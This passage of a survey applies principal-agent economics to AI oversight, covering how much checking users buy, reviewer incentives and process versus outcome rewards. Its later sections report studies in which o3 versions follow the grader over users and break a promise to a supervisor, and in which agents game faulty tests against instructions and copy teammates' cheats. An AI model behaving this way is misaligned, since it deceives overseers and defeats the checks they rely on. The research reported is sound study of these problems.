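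The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this is an agency problem, and that the large literature on such problems gives no support for losses on that scale. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to what the agent does. Suppose AI raises the value of a company's work from $100 million to $1 billion, and agency failures waste a fifth of it in both cases. The company still ends up with $800 million instead of $80 million. The failures would have to waste more than 92 percent of the $1 billion to leave the company worse off than before.

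Hanson also notes that standard models already assume perfectly rational agents, who typically extract only modest rents. His example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers, so Hanson thinks those who believe AI is different need to show why.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that economists study agents under strong institutions, which punish the worst betrayals. He lists child monarchs overthrown by their agents, including Edward V of England, whose protector deposed him and probably had him killed, and the ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. A commenter objected that picking out deposed children proves little, and that it would be more useful to compare how often advisers deposed children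 and adults. That comparison would isolate the effect of the gap in ability. Armstrong replied that he had wanted an example of agency failure that the economics literature leaves out.

Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Hanson's evidence. If every model assumes a perfectly rational agent, then no model varies how clever the agent is, and the literature could not have shown that cleverness matters. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and found only two papers. In a separate exchange, Hanson maintained that such models exist and show no large added rents. When asked for examples, he linked to three papers, but the person who had asked replied that none fit.

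Carlier and Davidson have two further objections. The first is that small changes in an agency model's assumptions can reverse its result, as happens in Prendergast's model. The second is that rents are too narrow a measure. Christiano told them that he expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents rather than unusually high ones, grow rich collectively, and end up with more influence over the future than people have, even if people are also richer than before. Agency theory can estimate what an agent earns but does not cover how it uses the money. On this reading, Hanson refuted a claim that Christiano was not making, although Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's interpretation was a natural one given the original essay.

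They also consider accidents in which the principal doesn't know that a harmful action is possible. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that such models are easy to write. If a principal rewards lower carbon emissions and overlooks a chemical reaction that lowers them but kills everyone, she gives the agent an incentive to cause it. Garrett suggested that economists may neglect these models because the conclusion follows so directly. Hanson replied in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's essay that real principals are often unaware of things too, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much.

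Foster and Young's hedge fund model provides a test that neither side used. In it, fully rational investors cannot tell a skilled manager from an impostor who imitates a 3 percent excess return but has a 26 percent chance of losing everything within ten years. An investor who spreads money over 100 impostors whose bets are independent loses about a quarter of what skilled managers would have delivered, the kind of moderate loss Hanson expects. If all 100 place the same bets, the investor has a 26 percent chance of losing everything at once. Christiano's scenario ends in this kind of correlated failure, with many automated systems breaking down together. The size of the danger may therefore depend more on how similar the agents are and how much their principals have entrusted to them than on how clever each agent is.

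Carlier and Davidson are more confident that people would notice if they lost control. They argue that people would promptly stop using AI if they could not enforce contracts with it. A commenter replied that people might keep using AI as long as the visible losses were small compared with the benefits, and so remain exposed to a rare disaster. Oz's investors would also have carried on under those conditions.

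### The gaps in a model's contract

Some people in this dispute treat a contract as a legal document that a court must enforce. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's essay argued that a developer instead sets the model's motivation directly, which makes the contract self-enforcing. The difficulty is then that the contract is incomplete.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is costly, and some terms are impossible to verify. Developers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. For example, nobody yet knows how to express some goals in a form a machine can learn.

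Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. The mover could have to pay for the damage, lose the job or a good reputation, or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such unwritten obligations the implied terms of the contract. They come from courts, customs and conscience, at little cost to the client.

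A longer list of rules would not replace them. If the boxes hold medical supplies for injured patients, breaking the vase may be right, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count that condemnation as a loss. They think this internal penalty is easier to reproduce in a machine than external penalties such as damages or exclusion.

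Implied terms make it safer to pay human agents for results by discouraging harmful shortcuts the principal never thought to forbid. Without such terms, a developer who rewards an AI only for results must either foresee the shortcuts or inspect the process. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, which reduces the problem, but a model can know a norm and still give it little weight. Redwood Research's examples of unintended behaviour include writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, which few programmers would think the developer wanted.

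Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a model's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good alignment, if human intervention sets back the aims of a badly aligned system more than those of a well-aligned one. Without that difference, the signal would not work. A forfeitable deposit failed to separate skilled fund managers from impostors because it cost both the same.

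## Models of how much checking the users of AI will buy

A user who hands a task to an AI agent must decide whether checking the result is worth the expense. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability p, an undetected error costs the user L, and a check that costs c catches a share d of errors. The user should buy the check when

(1 − p) · L · d > c

Unlike most of the earlier audits, this check reduces losses by catching errors rather than deterring them. L also includes the losses from any later tasks that the same flaw would have spoiled.

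Suppose a company has an AI agent draft its contracts and can pay a lawyer $500 to read each one. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above.

| Change | Error rate 1 − p | Loss L | Detection rate d | Value of a check | Cost c | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $20,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $500 | Yes |
| The AI makes fewer errors | 4% | $20,000 | 50% | $400 | $500 | No |
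| The company gives it bigger contracts | 4% | $50,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $500 | Yes |
| The remaining errors are harder to spot | 4% | $50,000 | 20% | $400 | $500 | No |
| Software does most of the reading | 4% | $50,000 | 20% | $400 | $100 | Yes |

Greater capability lowers the error rate, which makes checks less valuable. It probably raises the loss from each error, because people trust a better system with more important work. It probably also lowers the detection rate, because the errors that remain tend to be ones a person would miss. Each check could take more or less time, because complex work takes longer to read, but an AI can also present its work in a form that is quick to check, such as a proof that a program can verify.

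Improving the AI can even let more errors through. At the starting values for L, d and c, the lawyer is worth hiring as long as the AI's error rate is above 5 percent. At 6 percent, the lawyer catches half of the errors, so 3 percent of contracts go out with a mistake. At 4 percent, the company stops checking, and 4 percent of contracts go out with a mistake. The company still gains, because the combined cost of errors and checks falls from $1,100 to $800 per contract, but anyone else hurt by the mistakes is worse off.

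### When a worker stops checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and use the output unchecked, or give it to an AI and check the output. The employer judges the employee by results and leaves them to decide how to do the work, including how closely to check the AI.

In their main numerical example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14. Checking with effort s, on a scale from 0 to 1, costs the worker s and catches this share of the AI's errors:

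1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

Here α is the worker's skill at checking. A worker with α = 1 catches half of the errors at half effort and two thirds at full effort. After finding an error, the worker redoes the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If redoing it costs 2.5, catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit and costs 1 per unit, so checking pays only if 8 × 2α × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or

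16α(1 − p) > 1

This is the purchase condition with L = 8, d = 2α and c = 1. At α = 1, the worker stops checking when the AI's success rate reaches about 94 percent. The table compares the worker's best choice with what the employer would prefer.

| AI's success rate p | Worker's effort | Errors caught | Effort the employer wants | Errors caught at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 1.00 | 67% |
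| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 60% |
| 99% | 0 | 0% | 0.06 | 11% |

A less skilled checker stops checking at a lower value of p. The cutoff is 87.5 percent at α = 0.5 and 75 percent at α = 0.25. If a more capable AI also makes errors that are harder to recognise, α falls as p rises, and both changes discourage checking.

The model assumes that the worker is just as likely to succeed at a task the AI got wrong as at any other. That is doubtful when the AI is better than the worker, since the worker may well fail at the same tasks. If the worker could fix only 40 percent of the AI's failures, catching one would be worth 3.1 instead of 8, and checking would stop once the AI's success rate reached about 84 percent. If the worker could fix fewer than 18 percent, catching an error would not be worthwhile, because the cost of redoing the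 task would exceed the expected gain.

### Sudden switches to AI

As the AI improves, the worker's checking effort falls gradually to zero. Before it reaches zero, the worker suddenly switches from doing the tasks by hand to delegating them. In the model, each delegated task brings the same expected gain or loss, so the worker delegates either all of them or none, and a tiny change in ability can switch the worker from one to the other.

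A faster worker can do the task by hand at a cost of 1, and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. If the worker's checking skill is 0.35, doing everything by hand is slightly better for the worker. At 0.36, the worker gives every task to the AI and checks with about three quarters of full effort. The chance of success drops from 75 to 74 percent, and the employer is worse off even though the worker is better at checking.

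A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose the fast worker is a poor checker, with α = 0.1. When the AI succeeds at 65 percent of tasks, delegating a task saves the worker 1 in effort but adds 1.4 in expected losses from failures, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, the added loss drops to 0.7. The worker then delegates every task without checking, and the overall success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent.

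Huang and colleagues find that the switch is more gradual if handing over a larger share of the work brings rising costs of its own, or if tasks vary in difficulty. An employer with many different workers would also see a more gradual change, because the workers would not all switch at once. In these variations, there are still gains for good checkers and losses from poor ones.

The model also assumes that the worker knows how reliable the AI is. A worker who thinks the AI succeeds 95 percent of the time will not check its work, even if the true rate is 80 percent and checking would be worthwhile. That mistake can last, because a worker who has stopped checking sees few of the AI's errors.

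Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases. The AI did so in 14 cases, and the clinician using the AI did so in 15, in about a third less time. They infer that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors and would do better working alone. The 9 percent comes from a net difference of one case, so it is weak evidence about clinicians.

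### Why the employer wants more checking

The employer in the example gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, nearly twice what the worker has at stake. It also bears only 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort, for example through higher pay for a heavier workload. Catching an error is worth 0.75 × 26 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75 to the employer, and a unit of checking costs it 0.3. It therefore wants some checking as long as

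125α(1 − p) > 1

At α = 1, the employer wants the worker to check the AI's output until the AI's success rate reaches 99.2 percent. Between 94 and 99.2 percent, the worker checks nothing.

Part of this gap exists only because the employer ignores most of the cost of the worker's effort. If we add the two parties' stakes and count the full cost of effort once, the condition becomes 55α(1 − p) > 1, and the cutoff is 98.2 percent. By that standard, the worker still stops too early, but the employer asks for too much.

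The employer could raise the worker's stake in the result, but keeping a worker with α = 1 checking an AI that succeeds 99 percent of the time would require a stake of 70 instead of 14. The employer could also pay for checking directly. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which would raise the worker's cutoff only from 94 to 95 percent. Raising it to 99.2 percent would require a reward that covered about 87 percent of the cost of the effort. The employer would also have to observe that effort, so the problem of process checking would recur, with the employer now checking the worker.

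### Keeping a reviewer attentive

Some companies hire people to review AI output, such as the labels an AI has given to images. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) ask what it costs a company to keep these reviewers attentive when it cannot see their effort. They build on Bastani and Cachon (2025), who called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose the company pays a bonus R for each correct answer. A reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars. The answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so the expected bonus is

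R · (1 − (1 − p)(1 − e))

Each extra unit of effort raises this by R(1 − p) and costs e, so the reviewer chooses e = R(1 − p). To sustain a given effort, the company must offer

R = e/(1 − p)

For an effort of 0.8, the bonus is $8 per answer if the AI errs 10 percent of the time and $800 if it errs 0.1 percent of the time, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100 raises the bonus by the same factor.

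The higher bonus gives the reviewer no stronger incentive to check. With either bonus, an attentive reviewer earns 64 cents more per answer than one who approves everything. But the careless reviewer collects $7.20 per answer at the lower bonus and $799.20 at the higher one, because the AI is usually right. This is an agency rent, and the company can't recover it by selling reviewers the right to do the work, since few of them could pay $799 per answer.

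The hundredfold increase applies to reviewers who are indifferent to risk and earn a fixed amount for each correct answer. Yin and colleagues also consider any pay rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct answers. They prove that, for a given number of tasks, the cost of sustaining effort still grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. But their lower bound on that cost rises much more slowly. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, it only triples as the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 percent. A cleverer pay scheme might therefore be much cheaper than a simple bonus.

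Their remedy is for the company to plant wrong AI answers in a small share ρ of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus B for each one corrected. The reviewer then chooses effort e = ρB, whatever the AI's own error rate. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error, a $16 bonus produces an effort of 0.8. The bonuses cost an average of 64 cents per task, the same as the difference that motivated the reviewer before.

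| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct answer | Bonus cost per real error caught | Bonus per planted error corrected | Bonus cost per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $98 | $16 | $8 |
| 1% | $80 | $9,980 | $16 | $84 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $999,800 | $16 | $842 |

Planting errors keeps the price of attention from rising as the AI improves, but the benefit of attention still shrinks. An attentive reviewer catches about 800 real errors in 10,000 ordinary tasks when the AI's error rate is 10 percent, but only 8 when it is 0.1 percent. At the lower rate, the planted-error scheme costs $842 per real error caught, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error would cost the company more than that. Yin and colleagues show how to get an attentive reviewer at a reasonable price, but the purchase condition still determines whether a company should want one.

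The planted errors must also look like real ones, or reviewers could learn to spot them and approve everything else without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Past mistakes look natural, but they include only errors that someone noticed. Altering answers has a similar limit, because the company must already know the right answer. The method can therefore keep people attentive to errors they can recognise, which may be a small share of the errors made by an AI more capable than its reviewers.

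Yin and colleagues tested a system that combines planted errors with a method for choosing which items to send to reviewers. They used two existing datasets, a survey taken after the 2020 US election and a collection of protein measurements. The system produced equally precise estimates for about 80 percent less money on the survey and 70 percent less on the protein data. They assumed the formulas for effort and its cost and paid no reviewers, so these are the savings the method could achieve if people behave as modeled.

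### Cheap work and expensive checks

AI can make work much cheaper to produce without making it cheaper to check, because people don't read any faster. Suppose a firm used to produce 1,000 reports a month, which was as many as its analysts could review. If AI lets the firm produce 100,000, the same analysts can review only 1 percent.

Making reports cheaper to produce doesn't by itself make any particular check less worthwhile, because the purchase condition doesn't include the cost of production. A report that deserved a $50 check when it cost $500 to write still deserves one when it costs 50 cents. But cheap production makes it profitable to produce many minor reports that aren't worth checking, and it creates more work for a limited number of reviewers, which drives up the price of a check. The share of unchecked work can therefore rise even if everyone continues to check the reports that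 matter most.

A firm can also rationally leave important work unchecked if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose an AI report earns a firm $100 when it is right and costs almost nothing to produce. The report is wrong 5 percent of the time, and each error costs the firm $200 and other people $2,000. A $50 check catches 80 percent of the errors in time to prevent both losses.

| Average value per report | Unchecked | Checked |
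|---|---|---|
| To the firm | $85 | $43 |
| To everyone, including the firm | −$15 | $23 |

The firm does best by skipping the check, even though unchecked reports do more harm than good overall and checked ones would be worth having. Making the firm liable for the whole $2,200 would raise a check's value to the firm from $8 to $88. Limited liability weakens this remedy, because a firm with less than $1,250 to lose would still skip the check.

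Checking may also become more expensive over time. People often learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI may take over those simpler tasks. Employers could still pay to train juniors, but the juniors can take the skill to another employer, so each employer has a reason to leave the training to others.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar conflict among individual users. Delegating to AI can suit each person, but if everyone does so without shared norms, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off, in this case with lower standards of shared knowledge. Hila argues that institutional rules and communication between users could reduce the damage.

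### Verification when firms share a risk

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that when others bear some of the losses, users can buy either too little checking or too much, because firms affect each other through both wages and risk.

Firms in this model give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values both its firm's expected profit and a proxy score from the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to test. This is a form of reward hacking, and Pinter calls the capacity spent on it "diversion".

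Verification in the model makes the proxy score less attractive to the agent but doesn't catch errors. Hidden tests work this way when they make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for a program that only appears to work. Buying an amount s of verification multiplies the weight the agent gives to the score by e⁻ˢ, so s = 0.7 roughly halves that weight. The cost rises with the square of s.

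If one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the firm's profit rises. If every firm verifies more, they all try to hire more people to work alongside the AI, but the number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and the agents move some of their capacity back to the proxy task. Each owner treats wages as given and so expects a larger gain from verifying more than owners get when they all do it. If this were the only link between firms, they would buy too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

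Shared risk has the opposite effect. In the model, more diversion across the economy raises the probability of an event that destroys part of everyone's income. An owner who verifies more makes this event slightly less likely, but has no reason to count the benefit to others. A lower risk also makes agents expect their firms to keep more of their profits, which encourages useful work. Owners buy too little verification if these benefits outweigh the wage effect.

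In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the shared event has a probability of about 4.3 percent and would destroy half of all income. The wage effect cancels only about a quarter of the benefit from lower risk, so a little more verification by every firm would raise welfare. If the shared risk were much smaller, the wage effect could outweigh that benefit.

Moving money from AI capacity to verification gives a clearer result. An owner who has chosen both amounts well gains equally from the last dollar spent on each. In the same example, suppose every firm raises s from 0.81 to 0.91 and cuts its capacity by about 4.5 percent, which keeps its total spending almost unchanged. The agents then divert about an eighth less capacity, and the chance of the shared loss falls from about 4.3 to 3.8 percent. Useful work rises very slightly.

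This shift works even when extra verification alone would not, because cutting capacity reduces almost nothing but diversion. At a given level of risk, useful work and wages hardly change, so the wage effect disappears, leaving the benefit of a lower shared risk. All the firms have to make the shift together. A firm that did so alone would barely affect the risk, and it would gain almost nothing because it already considers its own spending balanced.

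Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises welfare under three main conditions. First, there must be a shared risk. Second, owners must already be choosing the positive amounts of capacity and verification that are best for them. Third, although more diversion raises the risk, which encourages still more diversion, each round of this feedback must be smaller than the last. The result doesn't establish that a government should subsidise verification, because firms might respond by changing their capacity in some other way.

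### Which predictions depend on the chosen numbers

The models disagree partly because they mean different things by a check and hold different things constant.

| Model | What checking does | What stays constant | Qualitative prediction | What depends on chosen numbers or formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Catches errors in AI output | Stakes and checking skill | Workers may check less than their employer wants, and may switch to AI abruptly | Cutoffs of 94 and 99.2 percent |
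| Yin and colleagues | Catches errors in AI output | The reviewer's ability to catch errors | Paying for accuracy costs ever more as AI improves, but planted errors avoid this | The hundredfold rise in the bonus, and savings of 70 to 80 percent |
| Pinter | Makes the AI less interested in its proxy score | The number of workers | With a shared risk, moving spending from capacity to verification can raise welfare | Whether more verification alone helps, and the size of any gain |

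The prediction that checking stops completely depends on how burdensome the first bit of checking is. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the first unit of effort is as burdensome as any other, so a worker stops checking when the AI is good enough. In the reviewer example, the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so the reviewer's attention shrinks with the AI's error rate but never reaches zero. Pinter's owners also buy at least a little verification whenever their agents would divert capacity. Real checks often take a lot of effort to start, because a reviewer must understand the task before finding any errors. This makes a complete stop more likely, and it may be sudden. When Huang and colleagues assumed that the first bit of effort catches very little, checking jumped between zero and a substantial amount instead of declining gradually.

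The prediction that better AI reduces checking assumes that the stakes stay constant. If users hand over more valuable work as AI improves, L can grow as fast as 1 − p falls, and demand for checks need not fall. Detection rates and the cost of checks can also change. None of these models includes a forecast of how all four terms will change together as AI improves.

Pinter made an unusual attempt to find realistic values by asking four language models for three assessments each. With their central estimates, Pinter's economic model implies that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the chance of a shared loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent a year. The low diversion mostly reflects the language models' initial assumptions. Two of the 36 alternative scenarios they supplied implied chances of loss of about 68 and 83 percent, so the range is too wide to show how much verification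 a firm should buy.

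## Training experiments that reward AI for steps or for results

When AI developers train a model, they can reward the individual steps of its work, which is called process supervision, or only the final result, which is called an outcome reward. Comparing the two is in one respect easier with models than with doctors or teachers. Researchers can train copies of the same model and decide which reward each copy gets, whereas people may choose their own contracts.

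Training an AI differs from contracting with people in two ways. First, a school that wants to know how its teachers teach must keep watching them, whereas a developer can label steps once and then use the trained model millions of times. Second, audits improve people's work mostly by giving them a reason to avoid faults. A step label also shows where the fault is, so it can help correct mistakes made through ignorance.

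People can't label everything a model writes during training, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns from examples to score new work. Developers who do this delegate the checking as well as the task.

### Marking the first wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school word problems. A program could check the final answers, which were all whole numbers, but people had to check the steps. Annotators saw the problem, a correct solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts.

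The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on at least one faulty step. Each model made 96 attempts at each problem, and the team selected one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model's scores. Imitating worked solutions counts as process supervision here because the solutions show every step.

| How the model learned | How it chose an attempt | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
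|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards for steps | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

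Rewarding final answers gave nearly the same accuracy as imitation, and people had to write only a few characters per problem instead of a full solution. But the reasoning was worse. Out of 100 problems, the model in the third row would give about 10 right answers with faulty reasoning, compared with about 3 for the model in the last row. One model calculated how many face masks a man used by stating that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total.

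The figures for reasoning are rough because raters judged only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4 percent figure would fall to 2.1 percent if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 22.8 percent if one rater was enough.

The reward model trained on outcomes had partly learned to judge steps. Its scores matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. When the team trained a model on these scores instead of on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

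### Eighty times as many labels

Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Labellers first had to pass a screening test. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since these exposed the model's mistakes. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

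Lightman and colleagues trained reward models to pick the best of another model's many attempts at each problem. They didn't use the labels to train the model that solved the problems. The reward model trained on steps estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a 98 percent chance at every step scores 82 percent. If the chance for one step drops to 50 percent, the score falls to 42 percent.

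The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-trained reward model to label solutions and trained all the small models on the same ones. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this fits the earlier near-tie at DeepMind, because a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels do better only when there are more of them.

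They call the result a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. Because they scored only final answers, the experiment shows that checking steps helps to find right answers, but it doesn't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

In both experiments the labellers could follow the mathematics and knew the correct answer, so they had a good chance of finding a mistake. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with computer chip design, where a developer can reward a layout for using little power and space, but labelling the steps that led to it would take detailed expert knowledge. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

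### Why DeepSeek rewarded results

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train a model that learned to reason almost entirely by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a program compared the model's mathematical answers with known ones and ran its code against tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. During training, the model's score on a competition for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

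DeepSeek's reason for leaving the reasoning alone was close to the economists' argument from specific knowledge. Human examples would limit the model to human methods, and the developers wanted it to find better ones. They had also tried rewarding steps and gave three objections:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to produce on a large scale.
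- A model in training learns to exploit a step-level reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that reward models that score individual steps are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. But in DeepSeek's experiments, the benefit during large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computing.

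The third objection applies equally to outcome rewards when a model judges the outcomes. DeepSeek used a reward model to score helpfulness, for which no simple rule exists, and found that the score could keep rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. It therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training. A fixed grading rule protected the mathematical training from this problem. Such rules are much easier to write for a final answer than for a line of reasoning, so outcome rewards have an advantage in mathematics and code that they lack in essay writing.

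### What developers use in 2026

Leading developers' division of training between steps and results is only partly public, but the evidence suggests that outcome rewards play a large part. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that frontier laboratories are still greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards. It also reports that they train heavily on coding, where unit tests often provide the grade.

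OpenAI also states on its alignment blog that it aims not to put strong training pressure directly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That policy leaves little room for rewarding the steps of that reasoning. The concern is that strong pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, and experiments in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) support this. Similarly, in Prat's argument, the hospital could learn nothing from the doctors' choices once it judged the doctors by them.

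Outcome rewards are the mainstream approach, but some researchers are looking for step-level information that doesn't depend on human labels or an exploitable judge. *VeriGate* (2026) says step-level reward models help locate mistakes during training, but advises against using them as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and replaces the learned judge with checks that a program can run on each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution reaches the right result, and rewards only that final judgement. The model also gets better at judging individual steps, much as DeepMind's outcome-trained reward model did.

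### Learning to follow the grader

An outcome reward can teach a model to do the task, or to do whatever earns a good grade. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes in the style its grader is said to prefer, the copies are following the grader over the users.

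The method generally gave the right answer on models that the team had trained to please a particular party. The team then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

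Another test, of honesty, had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
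|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it had learned that honesty earned a high grade, and much less honest otherwise. A developer who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had improved the model's character.

In the multitask model, a teacher neglects whatever the test leaves out, and the school can fix this by measuring the neglected task too. An accurate measure of honesty would help less with an AI like the late version of o3, because it might keep its promises only in situations that appeared to be graded.

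Training a model to cheat by exploiting tests strengthened the same tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the grader's average influence on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the influence rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from versions without the safety training that developers normally add. The study also has no comparison group rewarded for steps. Step rewards also come from a grader, so they might teach a model to follow that grader instead.

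### Cheating that spreads between agents

Outcome checks can also affect models after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit code that failed or report the fault, or it could pass by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. The models' weights were fixed, so nothing they did earned a training reward.

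When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

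When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied widely among other models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

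This resembles the multitask problem, because passing the tests was measured and obeying the rule wasn't. The usual explanation is that a bonus pulls effort away from unrewarded work, but that doesn't apply directly here because the agents earned nothing by passing. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission. When the record included a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. That so many still copied suggests they were also copying because the record contained a method that worked.

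Process checking caught nearly all the cheats but didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. A plain warning from an honest teammate worked better in some settings. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the cheat had already been accepted, however, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

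Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

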